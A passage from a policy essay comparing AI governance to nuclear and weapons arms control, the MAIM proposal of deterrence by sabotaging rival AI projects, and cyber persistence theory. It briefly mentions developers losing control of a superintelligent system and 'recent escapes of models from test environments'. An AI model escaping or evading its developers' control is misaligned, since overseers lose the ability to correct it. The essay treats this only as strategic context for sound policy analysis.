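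Resilience looks much weaker in biology. Disease surveillance, better ventilation and faster vaccine production would all help against a pandemic, but they take years to build, and there is no equivalent of a spam filter. A policy of recovering from attacks and learning from them also assumes that society will still be able to do so after the first attack, which is a reasonable assumption for phishing but much less so for an engineered pathogen.

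The two policies are also more compatible than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. A government could keep a dangerous model from the public for a year and use that time to fix vulnerable systems. A temporary restriction is of little use unless somebody fixes them. Their argument is more convincing against governments that restrict models but neglect the defences.

### What past arms control suggests about limiting uses

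States have tried to limit particular weapons for centuries, and Scharre and Lamberth searched that record for lessons about AI. Their cases range from ancient prohibitions on poison to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, and include early attempts to ban the crossbow. They count arms control as successful if it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used, and they treat success as a matter of degree because even good agreements have violators. To explain success, they start from lists of factors by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both consider a weapon's effectiveness arguably the most important.

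The study is qualitative, so it doesn't measure how much each factor contributes. Because it focuses on weapons that somebody tried to control, it also provides little evidence about why states didn't try to control others.

Scharre and Lamberth divide the factors into desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horribleness, which includes cruel injuries, indiscriminate killing and the risk of destabilising a crisis. Military value usually matters more. Most states have given up poison gas, while the nuclear powers have kept nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering but are uniquely effective. This weakens the argument that a WMD label would restrain states through stigma, because horror seems to restrain them most when their armies can do without the weapon. The pattern has exceptions, and gas is partly one of them,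 since it has some military value, if only because it forces the enemy to fight in masks.

The feasibility of arms control depends on whether the line between permitted and banned conduct is clear, whether states can comply, whether they can tell if others are complying, and how many must agree. On clarity, Scharre and Lamberth report that complete bans on a weapon have generally held better in wartime than rules that allow it in some circumstances, which is a problem for anyone who wants to regulate uses. Maritime law once required a submarine to surface and take a merchant ship's crew on board before sinking the ship. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities. German bombers then hit central London by mistake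 in August 1940, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler launched the Blitz.

A government can regulate uses by banning one application of a technology altogether, or by permitting a weapon and restricting when and against whom soldiers may use it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers takes the first approach and has worked so far. It prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, but it doesn't limit a laser's power, and armies may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily.

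Scharre and Lamberth think rules about a weapon's purpose also survive technical change better than detailed specifications. In 1899 diplomats banned gas only when it was delivered by projectiles, and in the First World War Germany released it from canisters. Their evidence therefore supports complete bans on narrow applications of AI. It gives less support to a rule that allowed AI-enabled cyberattacks but put power stations off limits, which would closely resemble the old rules on bombing cities.

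They name few AI applications that states could limit:

- For swarms of small drones that attack people, Lamberth and Scharre suggest a ban on all small armed drones, however simple their software, since other states can see a drone but not its code.
- For autonomous ships, they suggest rules of behaviour near other vessels, inspired by the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea.
- For the most capable models, they would restrict access to the large numbers of chips needed for training.

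The limits on drones and ships would do nothing to stop a hacker with a laptop. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity, but they also think the United States may need export controls on models trained for purposes such as cybersecurity or generating new chemical compounds. They give the good reason that large general-purpose models have security-relevant capabilities by default.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

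The *Foreign Affairs* essay also questions whether nuclear governance worked as well as its admirers think. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states would have nuclear weapons within a decade, but only nine do today. The essay explains this by factors other than the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors, which often get the credit. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under heavy American pressure, and Israeli air strikes destroyed those of Iraq and Syria. Sweden and Switzerland decided against the bomb because of the cost. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined to build it and did. The essay also attributes the absence of nuclear war partly to luck, citing a Soviet submarine that nearly fired a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

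If this history is right, an inspection agency for AI would not reproduce the nuclear result by itself. Governments could still apply pressure, but cost would be a much weaker barrier because copying a finished model is cheap. Public support is also a problem, the essay argues, because AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action, and the recent escapes of models from test environments are too remote from most people's lives to have that effect. It concludes that nuclear history is a useful starting point but doesn't provide a template.

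Hatz is more sympathetic to the comparison. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that draws lessons for AI from nuclear history or strategy, and sorted the 43 works she found by the problem they address.

| Problem | Nuclear precedents | Lessons that researchers drew |
|---|---|---|
| Early development | Wartime secrecy and the failed 1946 Baruch Plan for international control | Secrets leak, and rivals reject plans that lock in one country's lead. |
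| International security | Deterrence and the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear concepts can clarify rivalry over AI, but AI competition as a whole is not an arms race. |
| International institutions | The International Atomic Energy Agency and arms control treaties | Copying one institution would be a mistake, and chips are easier to monitor than software. |
| Domestic safety | Regulation of nuclear power and liability law | Developers should show in advance that their risks stay below set limits. |

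The writers Hatz reviewed knew well that AI differs from nuclear weapons. Her main finding is that the comparison is useful even without close similarity, because it provides a vocabulary for strategy, warns of policies that are likely to fail, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. Hatz included only works that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, so writers who think the comparison useless were unlikely to appear in her sample. Her finding is still a reasonable argument for studying nuclear history, but a much weaker one for labelling AI a WMD, which requires AI to resemble the weapons already in that class.

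A comparison can also be useful for one policy but not another. Hatz found the literature on domestic safety, which compares AI to nuclear power stations rather than bombs, quite optimistic. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from CISAC, Stanford University's security centre, argues that nuclear winter, the long cooling that could follow a nuclear war, is a better comparison. It warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

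Supporters of weapons-style controls also reply that nuclear technology was dual-use. Reactors generate electricity and produce medical isotopes, and in 1953 President Eisenhower proposed giving countries access to nuclear technology if they agreed not to use it for weapons. Its civilian value didn't prevent strict controls, although the controls sometimes failed. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. But civilian nuclear technology involves a limited number of large plants, while millions of people use AI.

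Chemistry is a better comparison because it is also a general-purpose technology. Scharre and Lamberth observe that states tried to ban poison gas without limiting civilian chemistry, and supporters of regulating uses want governments to treat AI the same way. But a chemical company can make plastics without making sarin, while a developer that trains a model to be good at programming and biology may also give the same model skills useful for hacking and making pathogens. If developers can remove those skills, or add safeguards that still work after somebody copies the model, governments can restrict only the dangerous applications. Otherwise, governments have to restrict the whole model or depend on defences at the point of attack.

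## The case for deterring rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects

Laws against misuse cannot stop a rival great power from building a dangerously powerful AI system, and export controls can only slow it down. Hendrycks and colleagues propose MAIM, their regime of threatened sabotage, to address this problem. They predict that states will make such threats whether or not anyone recommends it, and they want governments to prepare so that the threats prevent a war instead of starting one. Someone could accept this prediction and still think the policy is bad.

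### Why a state might sabotage a rival

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone could develop weapons much faster than its rivals, and might even find a way to disable their nuclear forces. Nobody could enforce a promise by that state to use the system peacefully. If the developers lost control of the system, other countries would be in danger too. A rival's project is therefore a threat whether it succeeds or goes wrong, and Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no great power would let a rival complete one without trying to stop it.

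Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, explain why a state that was only slightly behind might fail to catch up. The first state to achieve "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help, could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to interfere.

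Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three steps and gives a rough probability for each. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
2. If so, China sabotages American AI projects enough to delay them by at least six months (60%).
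3. If that happens, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Each later figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the chance of all three is $0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6$, or about 25%. The three probabilities are one analyst's guesses, but they show how the prediction can be unlikely even when every step is more likely than not.

In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that China would have so much to fear. He argues that even very advanced AI could not reliably destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, or stop all of its missiles. Nobody could test such an operation realistically beforehand, and the defender could use decoys or keep its command systems off any network. A nuclear-armed state could therefore still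 resist coercion by a far more advanced one.

Even if Fearon is right about the weapons, governments may not act as he expects. In another essay in the collection, Karl Mueller, an analyst at RAND, points out that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, so a government might attack because it wrongly feared losing its deterrent. Mueller also sees a reason for China to hold back. It may prefer to let American companies do the pioneering research and then steal the results, and sabotage would damage the research it hoped to steal.

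Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that in 2025 data centres were too large and gave off too much heat to move underground easily, security at most AI companies was lax, and the supply of advanced chips depended on a few fragile links. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article presenting the same proposal, makes the more cautious prediction that MAIM will *become* the default. That seems closer to the truth. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, notes that apart from export controls there have been no visible threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. The industry's weak defences show that states could sabotage one another's projects, but a deterrence regime also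 requires a state to threaten sabotage and a rival to change course in response.

### The escalation ladder

MAIM ranks hostile acts by severity so that a state can increase the pressure gradually. The state starts with espionage to learn what its rival is building. If it finds a threatening project, it can move on to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres and their power supplies. The most severe step is to threaten things unconnected with AI.

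Gradual escalation gives the rival several chances to back down. MIRI adds that it also lets the attacker learn whether milder measures work, which nobody knows in advance.

The ladder could also give governments an alternative to war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost all hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its models. A cyberattack that delays the project by a few months gives such a country time to negotiate. This is a good argument for MAIM if governments really are frightened enough to consider war, but if they aren't, a doctrine of sabotage introduces a new danger.

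### Measures to make the threats stable

Hendrycks and colleagues want both sides to know the steps of the escalation ladder in advance, and to know that the other side knows them too. Otherwise a government might mistake a minor cyberattack for the start of a war. If it recognises the attack as a low step on the ladder, it can stop the offending project and expect the attacks to end. Hendrycks and Khoja also propose continuing talks about which projects would provoke sabotage. The two governments would need to keep talking during an attack, when a misreading would be most dangerous.

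They also want companies to build data centres away from cities. An attack would then kill fewer people, so the victim would be less likely to respond with a wider war. Delaney suggests keeping data centres away from critical military and civilian infrastructure for the same reason. Remote sites make the threat more believable because the attacker would risk less by carrying it out, but that lower risk also makes an unprovoked attack more tempting.

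Deterrence by sabotage depends on transparency. If inspectors, perhaps with help from AI tools, can tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots, a state is less likely to attack the wrong one, and its rival can avoid sabotage by showing that its work is harmless. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to obtain this transparency by threatening sabotage, and MIRI points out that the reasoning is circular. A state cannot credibly threaten to punish a forbidden project it cannot detect, and it would gain the means to detect one only if the threat had already worked. It could threaten something easier to find, such as factories, but most governments would treat that as blackmail and resist.

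Finally, states would avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals saw it as a drastic escalation. The reasoning resembles the case against missile defence, since a project that nobody could sabotage would frighten other states. This is in some tension with the nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which recommends that companies secure their model weights against terrorists. A company could in principle keep out terrorists while remaining exposed to Chinese intelligence, but that would be an odd goal to give its security staff.

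The earlier formula, in which an attacker acts if $pB - qC > R$, applies here if the "attack" is a bid for AI dominance. Exposed data centres lower $p$, the bid's chance of success. The known escalation ladder and the remote sites raise $q$, the chance that rivals will respond. Transparency raises $R$, the value of holding back, because rivals should leave a state alone if it can prove its restraint.

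### How far MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What is threatened | The attacker's cities and population | An AI project, and other targets if that fails |
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance, such as fully automated AI research |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
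| What has to survive | Enough nuclear weapons to retaliate | The ability to sabotage the rival's project |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Both sides' populations | Both sides' AI infrastructure |

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, as Wildeford stresses in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, but AI research becomes automated gradually. Delaney and MIRI both worry about "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps too small to justify an attack individually. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague thresholds can still deter. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has yet taken down the US power grid. But a government gives up almost nothing by leaving the grid alone, whereas staying well clear of a vague line in AI research means giving up useful technology,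 so governments have much more reason to test where that line is.

MAIM also differs from mutual assured destruction in how retaliation affects deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, missiles that survive a first strike keep the peace by deterring anyone from launching one. But a state whose data centres have been hit could still use its army, hackers or nuclear weapons against the saboteur, and the saboteur's knowledge of this weakens the threat of sabotage on which MAIM depends. For this reason, Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of the cold war, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first.

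Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation, because it works by disrupting a project before it succeeds. They call the comparison with mutual assured destruction a teaching aid, and note that the nuclear doctrine survived even though its assumptions often looked doubtful. This is a fair answer to critics who reject MAIM merely because it differs from nuclear deterrence, but it also means that the long nuclear peace is little evidence that MAIM would be stable.

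### Deterrence or preventive attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the sabotage "preventive", while Hendrycks and Khoja call it preemption and compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. It is prevention in the usual sense, since building a powerful AI system is not an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja try to justify calling it preemption by arguing that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war.

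In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published about a week after the MAIM proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that the threat is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, since the state seeking dominance is the one coercing others. Their reply is persuasive if the threatened state really is seeking dominance, but a company in that country might be building much the same system to sell software or design drugs.

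A threat of preventive attack can still deter if the rival knows which projects would provoke sabotage and is left alone when it avoids them. If the saboteur strikes whatever project gets ahead of its own, the rival gains nothing by restraint, and the sabotage is prevention rather than deterrence. Secrecy causes a similar problem. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of losing a project discourages a state regardless of who causes the loss. But they also want early attacks to signal that the rival has crossed a line. The rival can't learn this from an unexplained failure in a data centre, which its engineers may well blame on a software bug.

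MIRI's essay describes tabletop exercises in which players acting for the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both sides but did not halt development in any exercise the author had seen. These exercises were few and are weak evidence about how real governments would act, but the players in them used sabotage to hold back their rivals' projects directly, and it did not deter either side from building.

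Hendrycks and Khoja come close to conceding this when they describe their measures as an attempt to turn "unstructured preemption" into deterrence. By their account, the default is a risk of preventive attack, and states might achieve deterrence if they adopted the measures. The claim that MAIM already exists is therefore hard to defend, except in the limited sense that states can sabotage one another.

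### Whether a stable equilibrium follows

Mazarr's later essay repeats the main objections from the RAND commentary. Neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so neither would believe the other's threat. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could use it to block the attack, so the threat might encourage states to develop superintelligence faster.

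Rehman and colleagues also argue that the penalty is too small. A state that halts its project loses the project, which is about all it would lose if a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well carry on and hope. The earlier formula makes this precise. Suppose that sabotage succeeds with probability $q$, that the project succeeds otherwise, and that holding back is worth 0. The state races if

$$(1 - q)B > qC$$

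where $B$ is the value of dominance and $C$ is whatever sabotage costs the state beyond what it would have lost by holding back. If $C$ is 0, as Rehman and colleagues suggest, racing pays unless sabotage is certain to work. With invented values of 100 for $B$ and 10 for $C$, sabotage has to succeed about 91% of the time to deter. If the saboteur threatens much more than the project, and $C$ rises to 400, a 20% chance is enough. MIRI reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic: sabotage that only delays a project deters too little, so MAIM would come to rely on wider punishment, which is much more likely to lead to war.

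Hendrycks and Khoja's partial answer is to threaten sabotage only over especially dangerous methods, such as intelligence recursion. A state that avoided these methods would then keep its data centres and most of its industry, while one that went ahead might lose them, so $C$ would be well above 0. This depends on saboteurs being able to distinguish the dangerous methods from other AI work.

Another criticism, which circulated online soon after the proposal appeared, uses game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Mutual nuclear restraint qualifies because a state that strikes first is destroyed in return. The critic argues that mutual restraint on AI doesn't qualify, because each state would do better by racing while the other held back. This follows if the inequality above holds for both states, but the critic makes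 it hold by treating the prize as potentially infinite, in which case no finite penalty could deter anyone. The same assumption would rule out nuclear deterrence if a first strike had even a tiny chance of winning permanent control of the world. The prize may also be smaller than it looks, because the winner could lose control of its own system. The objection therefore doesn't show that restraint is impossible, though it remains strong if the prize is large but finite and sabotage is unreliable.

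Even two governments that wanted restraint could abandon it out of fear. Rehman and colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, and so considers attacking first. The danger is greater if neither side can see clearly what the other is doing.

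Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from any race to superintelligence. They add that MAIM could be useful even if it failed to stop a determined state. That state would have to spend money protecting its project, leaving less for research. If it also refused all talks and inspections, its rivals would have good evidence of hostile intentions and could consider what Hendrycks and Khoja call "sober next steps".

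These benefits are much more modest than a stable peace. The evidence of hostile intentions is also ambiguous, because a state that merely feared sabotage would protect its data centres too. And if the next steps include a large attack, the rivals again face the choice between war and subjugation that MAIM was meant to avoid.

Some critics would therefore drop the threat. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each hides, disperses and defends its own. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise hope to deter attacks by making the American AI industry resilient enough to withstand them. Mueller admits in the RAND collection that protection is expensive and that an attacker can choose whichever weak point remains. Mazarr acknowledges there is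 too little trust for promises alone to work. His proposal depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one side total power. If it arrived suddenly, a well-protected leader is what its rivals would fear most.

### The multi-sovereign variant

One variant, multi-sovereign deterrence, is designed to keep the threat of intervention while making it easier to carry out and harder to misuse. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing power into a few secure sites, where member states could monitor its use. This is meant to reduce MAIM's dependence on espionage, since a large stock of chips outside those sites would be suspicious.

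The organisation could respond to a violation by withdrawing access to its best models, then to all its advanced models, and finally to computing power. A large enough minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could also switch off computing equipment remotely. Militarily strong members could still attack a site as a last resort, which is why the sites would be far from cities. The threat of a remote shutdown is more believable than the threat of a missile strike, and it would give small countries a role in deterrence, which MAIM leaves to the great powers.

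Two states with equally good models could still race to automate their industries and armies, each fearing that the other would cut more corners. Under this variant, the organisation would therefore monitor how members used AI as well as how they developed it.

The minority veto is risky because it stops a group of friendly states from shielding a dangerous project but also lets a hostile bloc shut down a harmless one. Setting up the organisation would be a bigger problem, because the leading countries would have to hand over control of most of the computing power that gives them their lead. To persuade them, the proposal relies partly on other states announcing in advance when they would intervene against projects outside the system. Until the organisation exists, those announcements are MAIM threats, and the leading countries would have the same reasons to doubt them.

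## The case for continuous competition, drawn from cyber strategy

Cyber strategists are familiar with doubts about whether anyone would believe a threat of sabotage, having argued for decades about whether threats can stop hackers. Many concluded that threats do little against everyday attacks, and some decided that a state should contest its rivals continuously instead. Applied to AI, this reasoning supports getting the best models first and staying ahead rather than accepting limits.

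### From nuclear analogies to doubt

Early writers on cyber deterrence borrowed from nuclear strategy. A state would announce which attacks it would not tolerate, build the means to retaliate, and so prevent those attacks altogether. The obvious difficulty was identifying the attacker. In 2010 William Lynn, the US deputy defence secretary, pointed out that a missile has a return address while a virus usually doesn't, and that tracing an attacker could take months. The Pentagon's cyber strategy of 2011 put more weight on defence than on retaliation.

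In 2012 hackers whom many linked to Iran wrecked about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. North Korea attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, and in 2015 a cyberattack cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours. Critics said deterrence had failed because it hadn't stopped these attacks. Its defenders could reply that nobody had launched anything worse. The political scientist Jon Lindsay accepted both points, arguing that deterrence works against the gravest attacks and usually fails against the rest.

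### Nye's four mechanisms

Joseph Nye thought the nuclear comparison set the wrong standard. The United States aims to prevent every nuclear attack because a single failure would be catastrophic. Police don't expect to prevent every burglary, and they have still done well if burglary falls by a third. Nye considered most hostile behaviour online closer to crime, so he asked which attackers a government could discourage from which acts, and listed four means of doing so.

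| Mechanism | Why an attacker holds back | Where it works best | Does it need attribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | The victim may retaliate | Major uses of force, and criminals whom police can reach | Yes |
| Denial | The attack will probably fail or take too much effort | Criminals and small states | No |
| Entanglement | The attack would damage something the attacker depends on | Large trading states such as China | No |
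| Norms | The attack would damage the attacker's reputation | States that care about their standing | To some extent |

Punishment need not involve hacking. In 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese officers for stealing trade secrets, and in 2015 it threatened sanctions. President Xi then promised that China would not steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. Nye took this as evidence that punishment could at least change China's declared policy. *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition and Deterrence in Cyberspace* (Miller and Pollard, 2019) reported that the theft was still going on years later.

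Nye's example of entanglement comes from outside cyberspace. In 2009 the Chinese military wanted to dump some of China's dollars to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. The central bank pointed out how much China would lose, and the government sided with the bank. North Korea, which trades little, has much less to lose from disrupting the world economy.

Nye doubted that states could make cyberweapons taboo, because the same program may be a weapon or an ordinary tool depending on who uses it. He thought a taboo on attacking certain targets, such as power grids in peacetime, was more realistic.

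AI affects denial more than it affects the other means of deterrence. Nye expected good basic security to keep out unskilled attackers, so that governments could concentrate on foreign intelligence services, which get through most defences eventually. If an AI model gives ordinary criminals something like the skills of an intelligence service, basic security will no longer keep them out and governments will have to deal with them too, unless defenders' tools improve as quickly.

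### Cyber persistence theory

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett went further than Nye and rejected deterrence as the main strategy for everyday cyber conflict. Their theory, which they set out at length in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), runs roughly as follows:

1. Networks connect rivals to each other, so they are in constant contact and can reach each other's valuable targets at any time.
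2. A state can use this access to gain a strategic advantage through many small operations, none of which amounts to an armed attack.
3. A threat of retaliation suits an opponent who is holding still and deciding whether to move, but online the opponent never stops moving.
4. Therefore a state becomes secure by holding the initiative, which means closing its own weaknesses before others find them and disrupting hostile operations before they succeed.

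The third premise is the most important. A government that suffers thousands of intrusions a year cannot retaliate for each one, and hackers learn to ignore a threat that it rarely carries out. In the earlier formula, where an attacker acts if $pB - qC > R$, the chance of punishment $q$ is tiny for any single intrusion. Persistent engagement, the doctrine based on this theory, mainly lowers $p$, the chance of success. Much of it is therefore deterrence by denial, conducted inside the attacker's own networks, and the theory differs less from Nye's account than the language suggests.

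Supporters of the theory apply it only below the level of armed conflict. They accept that the threat of a military response still deters a cyberattack as destructive as a bombing raid, according to a study for the British defence institute RUSI (Hurel and Mott, *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, 2025).

Fischerkeller and Harknett also claimed that rivals had tacitly agreed to keep this contest short of war, and that continuous operations therefore carried little risk of escalation. Miller and Pollard support persistent engagement but reject this idea of "agreed competition". They point out that the United States never agreed to election meddling or the theft of trade secrets, and that a rival may respond to a cyber operation with sanctions or troops. Their criticism matters even more for AI, since a government that considers its leading AI project vital is unlikely to treat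 an attack on it as acceptable competition.

### What changed in 2018

In 2018 US Cyber Command, which handles the military's network defence and attack, published a vision statement that called for engaging adversaries continuously. The Defense Department's strategy of the same year called for it to "defend forward" by disrupting hostile activity at its source. President Trump also made it easier for commanders to get approval for offensive operations. Cyber Command did not reject deterrence as completely as the theorists did. Its vision statement says that persistent action can "deter aggression".

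Defenders of the doctrine most often credit it with protecting the 2018 congressional elections. According to press reports, Cyber Command disrupted the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind a large social media campaign. Miller and Pollard concluded this reduced the risk to the election without any apparent retaliation, though they conceded Russia might improve its methods in response. The press also reported that the United States had placed offensive tools in Russia's power grid, and Hurel and Mott connect this to the new approach.

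The operation against the Russian agency is thin evidence for persistent engagement. Trump confirmed in a 2020 interview with the Washington Post that he had authorised it, but nobody can say what the agency would otherwise have achieved. While the doctrine was in force, Chinese hackers reportedly got into American communications, transport, energy and water systems. Supporters can say that there would have been more intrusions without persistent engagement, but persistence theorists did not accept the same argument from supporters of deterrence.

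Goldman, by then a senior strategist at the National Security Agency, told a NATO conference in May 2025 that the United States wanted to constrain opponents' options "before they act". The doctrine remains influential in Washington, whatever its results.

### Applying the argument to AI

American officials usually justify pursuing AI superiority as a race to be won and seldom appeal to cyber doctrine, but the two arguments lead to similar policies. The country with the better model can use it to search its own software for flaws before a rival has an equally good one. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier.

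How much a head start is worth depends on how quickly people repair what the model finds. If they repair half of the remaining flaws every $h$ months, then a lead of $L$ months lets them repair a share of

$$1 - 2^{-L/h}$$

before the rival catches up. As an invented example, take a six-month lead. If ordinary software has an $h$ of two months, its owners repair about 88% of the flaws in time. If industrial equipment has an $h$ of 24 months, its owners repair only 16%. Extending the lead to two years would raise that to 50%, but so would repairing the equipment four times as fast with the existing lead. For power stations and waterworks, money for repairs may therefore be a better investment than a longer lead.

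The doctrine's other recommendation is to disrupt adversaries every day. AI agents could do this on a scale human teams could not, but such disruption conflicts with repairing flaws, because rivals often run the same software. If a government wants to exploit a flaw in a Chinese network, it has to leave the same flaw unrepaired at home. Intelligence agencies have always faced this choice, and they will face it far more often if a model finds thousands of flaws.

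Finally, proponents of continuous competition favour staying ahead over agreeing to limits. NIPP, an American defence think tank, describes AI as an industrial competition over chips, factories, talent and energy. It argues that arms control, which was built to count and cap weapons, is no use in such a competition. A country that accepted a cap would also give up the initiative, which is the source of its security according to persistence theory.

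Persistence theory gives less support to the idea of winning. Its theorists think a state has to keep regaining the initiative, while politicians tend to describe AI as a race with a finish. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* objects that no single threshold in AI confers a decisive or permanent advantage. That is a good objection to the politicians' view, but it is consistent with persistence theory.

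### What American officials say about a lead

President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race". Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* quotes a more ambitious aim, "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, argued that every month mattered because the lead was only six to nine months.

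In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could hold productive AI talks with Beijing "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He doubted that the talks would be happening if China were that far ahead instead.

A stronger claim, that Washington wants a lead of up to two years before it negotiates an agreement, rests on weak evidence. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) attributes it to "US policymakers" but names none and cites no document. The claim may describe a proposal circulating among advisers. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council, makes a similar case publicly in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He recommends combining targeted dialogue with maximum pressure, which is not the same as postponing negotiations until the lead reaches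 two years.

The government's conduct is ambiguous. In May an expert told the Los Angeles Times, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. By September the two countries had agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks rightly says that these measures aren't arms control, since they limit nothing and provide no means of verification. Washington is evidently willing to talk while it holds its present lead, but it has not shown that there is any size of lead at which it would accept limits.

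Mahmood bases the case for waiting on past strategic arms agreements between two states, which he argues came either when the two were roughly equal or after the weaker one decided that it could not win and should settle. If the United States stopped China from smuggling chips and renting them abroad, the US lead would grow, and China might accept a deal to avoid a worse one later. But a state whose lead is growing also has less reason to offer a deal. *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, predicts that pressure would make China build up its own capacity, which Washington would then treat as a new threat.

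It would also be hard to know when the lead had reached two years. The Cipher Brief put it at two to three months in April 2026, while Mahmood cites estimates of six to twelve months. In October, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, put it at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

Sullivan added that staying ahead should not come at the expense of safety. A lead can allow for caution, because a country that is six months ahead could spend three months on testing and still be in front. Amodei similarly wants companies to slow down but wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports. His company, Anthropic, argues that the democracies' main task is to avoid squandering their advantage in computing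 power.

Trump has been less single-minded than his slogans suggest. By September 2026 he was open to selling China some fairly advanced chips, and his administration had held back from a harsh crackdown on smuggling. NDTV explains that China could restrict the rare earths that American manufacturers need, and that American data centres use many Chinese components. These dependencies are an example of what Nye calls entanglement, and they restrain the United States in this case.

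### Two rival readings of the cyber record

Hurel and Mott accept much of the persistence theorists' diagnosis but want to keep deterrence. They propose "cumulative" deterrence, in which a government responds to hostile acts through a long campaign and measures success by whether attacks become less frequent or less harmful over time. The campaign would use sanctions, diplomacy and indictments as well as hacking, tailored to each adversary. It would concentrate on attacks of medium severity, since Hurel and Mott think planning for a single catastrophic attack distracts from the ones that actually happen.

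Albania cut diplomatic ties with Iran in 2022 over a cyberattack. That sent a clearer signal than Costa Rica's response to a ransomware attack the same year, when it declared a state of emergency but never officially linked the criminals to Russia. But public blame may have less effect each time a government uses it.

Cumulative deterrence has an advantage over persistent engagement because it gives a government something to do when hacking back would be useless or dangerous. But it demands much more coordination between ministries, which Hurel and Mott acknowledge is one of the biggest difficulties. The programme is sensible but doesn't yet have much evidence behind it. Their study draws on a rapid literature review and consultations with eight experts, and it leaves the question of which measures work to a later paper.

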